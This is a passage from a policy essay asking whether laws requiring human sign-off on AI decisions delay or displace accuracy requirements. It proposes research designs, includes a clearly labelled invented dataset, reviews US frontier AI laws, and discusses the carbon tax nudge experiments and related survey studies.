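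| Postponement | Performance requirements come later in places that adopted sign-off first, compared with similar places that didn't | Performance requirements come at the same time or earlier |

A study of offsets should record what the assessor accepted and the evidence for accepting it. A weaker credit model is less dangerous to borrowers if the assessor saw tests showing that the bank's officers catch most of the model's errors.

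### Do reviewers appear where they remove a duty?

Comparing one employer's behaviour under different laws would be better evidence than counting reviewers, which proves little because firms employ them for many reasons. For example, a company might use the same CV-scoring software to hire in New York City and Chicago. If its recruiters began giving the score less weight only for New York jobs, and only once the city started enforcing its audit law in July 2023, the law's exemption would be the likely reason.

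The software's logs could show whether those recruiters' review is nominal. If New York recruiters sign more decisions than their Chicago colleagues but spend no more time on them, the extra signatures probably involve no extra judgment.

Researchers can compare the same firms before and after a change in the law. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 made a nominal signature less useful to lenders, so critics would expect some lenders to have since dropped their nominal reviewers or given them real power. In January 2026 the FDA made clinician review more useful to the makers of some medical software, so those makers should have started designing products around it.

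### Do assessors ask for less?

Technical files, in which developers tell assessors how well their systems work, could show whether assessors accept higher error rates when a system has a human reviewer. A researcher could compare the accepted error rates for systems with the same purpose, some with a reviewer and some without. The FDA already publishes summaries for imaging software of both kinds. Platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act are less useful because their error rates aren't comparable.

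Even with good files, it would be hard to tell cause from effect. If developers add a reviewer because they know their system is weak, reviewed systems would look worse even if assessors held every system to the same standard. Systems exempt from the law may have no file.

An experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could send assessors an invented file for a credit model and randomly vary the model's error rate and whether an officer confirms each decision. Suppose most assessors accept an error rate of at most 5 percent when the model works alone, but 8 percent when an officer is present. The reviewer in the earlier worked example, who corrects 40 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of correct decisions, would bring an 8 percent error rate down only to 5.7 percent, so these assessors would be overestimating how much she helps. Researchers could also give some assessors a file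 that states her catch rate, to see whether that makes them stricter.

Contracts are another possible source of evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, contracts settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. If a hospital that promises to have doctors check every output gets a weaker accuracy guarantee from its supplier than one that doesn't, the hospital and supplier have themselves negotiated a trade of guaranteed accuracy for human review.

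### Did the performance requirement come later?

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* gives the idea of postponement some theoretical support. In its mathematical model, firms can regulate themselves to head off activists or the state. This option saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A sign-off rule is a legal duty, so the model doesn't describe it directly, but such a rule could cause delays similarly.

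#### Reading the drafts

The most direct evidence of substitution would be an early draft that contains a test, a later draft that replaces it with a review clause, and a record of someone arguing that review made the test unnecessary. Without that record, the sequence could be a coincidence. Drafting histories can also count against the critics. In the copyright directive, human review was already in the text when legislators added a requirement that filters must meet.

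Researchers should decide what would count as displacement before they read the files, since almost any long negotiation contains a few sentences that support either view. They should also read lobbyists' comments, such as those submitted before New York narrowed its hiring rule. This method can't detect requirements that nobody proposed because a human reviewer already seemed to be enough. Interviews with the drafters might reveal them, although people's memories of why they didn't do something are unreliable.

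#### Comparing places

If one state adopts a sign-off rule in 2020 and a similar state adopts it in 2024, the second state shows what might have happened in the first without the rule during those four years. A researcher can record when each state introduces a performance requirement, and check that both were moving toward one at a similar pace before 2020. Comparing many states with different adoption dates makes the result depend less on any one unusual legislature.

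Sign-off requirements would be fairly easy to code in such a study. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) has a five-level scale that runs from no requirement for human oversight to a human in the loop for all critical decisions. A researcher would also need an equally detailed scale for performance requirements, and dates for both kinds of requirement.

American states are a promising source of evidence because their approaches to human oversight differ. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares recommendations from state AI committees. Georgia's committee suggested that policymakers "encourage" human-in-the-loop systems, New Jersey's told agencies to keep humans "actively involved" when they use generative AI, and Oregon's wanted a framework for deciding which uses need a human. These are only recommendations, so the researcher would have to find out which became binding.

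Other collections are less suitable. All of Green's 41 documents concern human oversight, so they offer no comparison group without it. The AI Act will bring in oversight and accuracy duties together across the whole EU, so no EU country will have one without the other. Utah's agreements with health companies vary more, because each sets its own terms for ending supervision, but there are only a few.

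### An invented comparison of 80 fields

Even a careful comparison can mislead if fields with and without sign-off rules differ in some other way. In a hypothetical study, a researcher finds 80 fields in which governments use AI, half with a sign-off rule, and counts how many gain a performance requirement within five years.

| Invented data | With a sign-off rule | Without a sign-off rule |
|---|---|---|
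| All fields | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |
| Fields with an agreed accuracy measure | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Fields with no agreed measure | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

A sign-off rule makes no difference to a field's chance of gaining a performance requirement, either among fields that had an agreed way to measure accuracy or among those that didn't. The top row combines the two groups, and there fields with a sign-off rule are 20 percentage points less likely to gain a requirement, which seems to prove the critics right.

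The gap in the top row arises because legislators required sign-off most often in fields with no agreed measure. They did so in 24 of those 32 fields, compared with 16 of the 48 fields that had an agreed measure. Fields with no agreed measure rarely gain a performance requirement, with or without a reviewer, so they lower the average for fields with sign-off rules. Defenders of sign-off are referring to this use of it when they say that a reviewer protects people while measures are being developed.

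The critics can reasonably reply that a sign-off rule may be the reason a field has no agreed measure. If legislators feel safe once an officer has to sign, they may stop funding the research that would produce one. The missing measure would then be part of the damage, and grouping fields by whether they have one would hide the effect the researcher wants to find. To avoid this, the researcher has to classify each field by whether it had an agreed measure *before* the sign-off rule was adopted, and then study separately whether sign-off slows the development of new measures.

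The sample is also too small to settle much. In the invented data, the estimated effect after the split is zero, but its margin of error is about 20 points either way, as large as the gap before the split. Halving the margin would require about 320 fields. There probably aren't that many, so researchers would have to compare individual laws or agencies instead, and laws copied from one another don't count as independent evidence.

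### Frontier laws: no reviewer and no threshold

Three American states have laws on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the largest AI models. If these laws require neither a human reviewer nor a minimum level of performance, a sign-off rule can't be the reason they lack a minimum.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks. It also sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026.

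| | Published framework and incident reports | Independent audit | Human sign-off on individual outputs | Required level of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Every year, from 2028 | No | No |

The numbers in the laws determine which companies are covered. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists "thresholds and mitigations for catastrophic risk" among the things a framework must establish, but the developer writes the framework and therefore chooses the thresholds.

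Illinois comes closest to an outside check. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions annual independent audits and publication of their results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls these compliance audits. An auditor could therefore find that a company had broken its own promises, but would have no official score to compare its model with.

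#### What explains the missing thresholds

California's records suggest an explanation unrelated to reviewers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and appointed a group of experts to suggest a different policy. After seeing that bill fail, legislators wrote one he would sign, SB 53. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

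Immature measurement also mattered. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not require audits. The committee's analysis of the earlier version (California State Assembly, 2025) says the 2030 start date was meant to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* (2025), the earlier proposals would also have required a "kill switch" for certain AI. So California's legislators gave up a form of human control along with the audits, which they would not have done if they had been replacing audits with human control.

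Industry pressure helped weaken New York's AI safety bill. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' duties after the technology industry objected to the stronger guardrails the sponsors wanted.

Vetoes, lobbying and a shortage of auditors can keep performance requirements out of a law whether or not it requires human sign-off. If a credit or hiring law requires a human reviewer but sets no performance threshold, a critic has to rule out these explanations before blaming the sign-off rule.

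The frontier laws are still a weak comparison group. They share the "same core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so they are closer to one observation than three. Case-by-case review was also never realistic for models that answer millions of questions a day. The critics could argue that published frameworks served the same purpose as reviewers do elsewhere, by giving legislators something easy to require. Illinois is some evidence against that argument, because its legislators adopted the template and added an audit less than a year after California's law was signed.

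### A carbon tax and a nudge

Legislators' motives are hard to infer from documents, but researchers can run experiments to test whether a mild policy weakens people's support for a strong one. In the best-known example, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on whether a green energy *nudge* reduces support for a carbon tax. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. This one enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

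*The Hidden Cost of Nudging* reports experiments prompted by an observation from the economist Richard Thaler. He had noticed that the only reference given for the claim that nudges displace stronger policies was a newspaper opinion piece co-written by Loewenstein. The claim that sign-off rules displace performance requirements has similarly weak support today.

Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt a tax of $40 per ton of carbon or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. In later experiments, the researchers instead varied the order and asked some people about the nudge before the tax.

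| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with the same wording | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied | 61% | 43% |
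| Order varied, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge didn't change support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem, but considering the tax first didn't reduce support for that nudge.

The result for public policy graduates matters most for sign-off rules. More than half of the 641 graduates had held a job where they influenced policy, and the researchers found the same effect when they looked at that group alone.

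#### What removed the effect

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent among people asked about it first and 60 percent among those who had just considered the nudge. Support was 72 percent when the researchers told people that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73 percent when they said instead that the tax revenue could be used to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

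The researchers conclude that the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem cheaply. If a sign-off rule works the same way, telling legislators how many errors reviewers miss might restore their interest in testing the system without turning them against review.

#### How far the result can be trusted

The effect varied a lot. The drops of about 8 points in both repeats of the original experiment and 10 points in the last experiment could each have been due to chance, though the pooled result from the climate experiments was clear. All the decisions were hypothetical, and a legislator who has to deal with colleagues, lobbyists and a budget may respond differently. A carbon tax also costs voters money in an obvious way, whereas the cost of validating a credit model falls mainly on banks.

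Other researchers have found mixed results on related questions. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A sign-off rule binds a whole industry by law, so it might meet that condition more easily than a voluntary programme.

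By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which companies' announcements of new practices could increase support for laws requiring those practices, depending on people's politics, possibly because the announcements alerted people to the problem. But critics of sign-off rules are worried about support for a different, stricter requirement, which the studies didn't measure.

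### The nearest experiments on AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a human review rule reduces support for an accuracy rule. The closest is *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, by Horvath, James and colleagues (2023). In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of invented systems for processing visas or parking permits, and asked which they preferred. The systems varied at random in several ways, including the algorithm's accuracy (80, 90 or 99 percent) and how much of the decision an official made.

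The researchers expected people to mind an inaccurate algorithm less when an official was more involved, which would mean that human involvement offsets inaccuracy in public opinion. They found little evidence of this. People tended to prefer more human involvement in two of the three scenarios, but the effect was small compared with that of accuracy. In the other, where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people preferred officials to make only a quarter of the decision.

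This is modest evidence against the critics, since it concerns ordinary people's views of a particular system, not legislators' views of a law. The researchers also told everyone the algorithm's accuracy, which the public rarely knows in practice. Without that information, the presence of a reviewer could displace a test by making people less likely to ask how accurate the algorithm is.

Surveys of support for AI regulation don't provide this evidence. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but the survey didn't vary human review. A similar survey that varied both human review and a tested error rate would show whether people care less about the error rate when a proposal includes a reviewer.

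A poll for an advocacy group is less similar to the carbon tax result than it looks. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent of likely American voters preferred a ban on local data centres to having them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative included safety rules. A data centre can't be both banned and regulated, so voters had to pick one option and may simply have preferred regulation. People in the carbon tax experiment could have had both policies and still turned down the tax.

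A direct test could copy the carbon tax design. One group would decide whether to require annual accuracy tests for credit models. A second would make the same decision but could also require an officer to confirm each refusal. A third would have an unrelated rule as the extra option, such as one on data storage. A fourth would have the officer option and see evidence of how many errors reviewers miss. If support for the tests fell only in the second group, the critics would have their first direct experimental evidence.

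Reliably detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent would require about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in all. Recruiting that many people is easy among the public but much harder among officials, whose views matter more here. Hagmann and his colleagues emailed 4,455 public policy graduates to get 641 responses.
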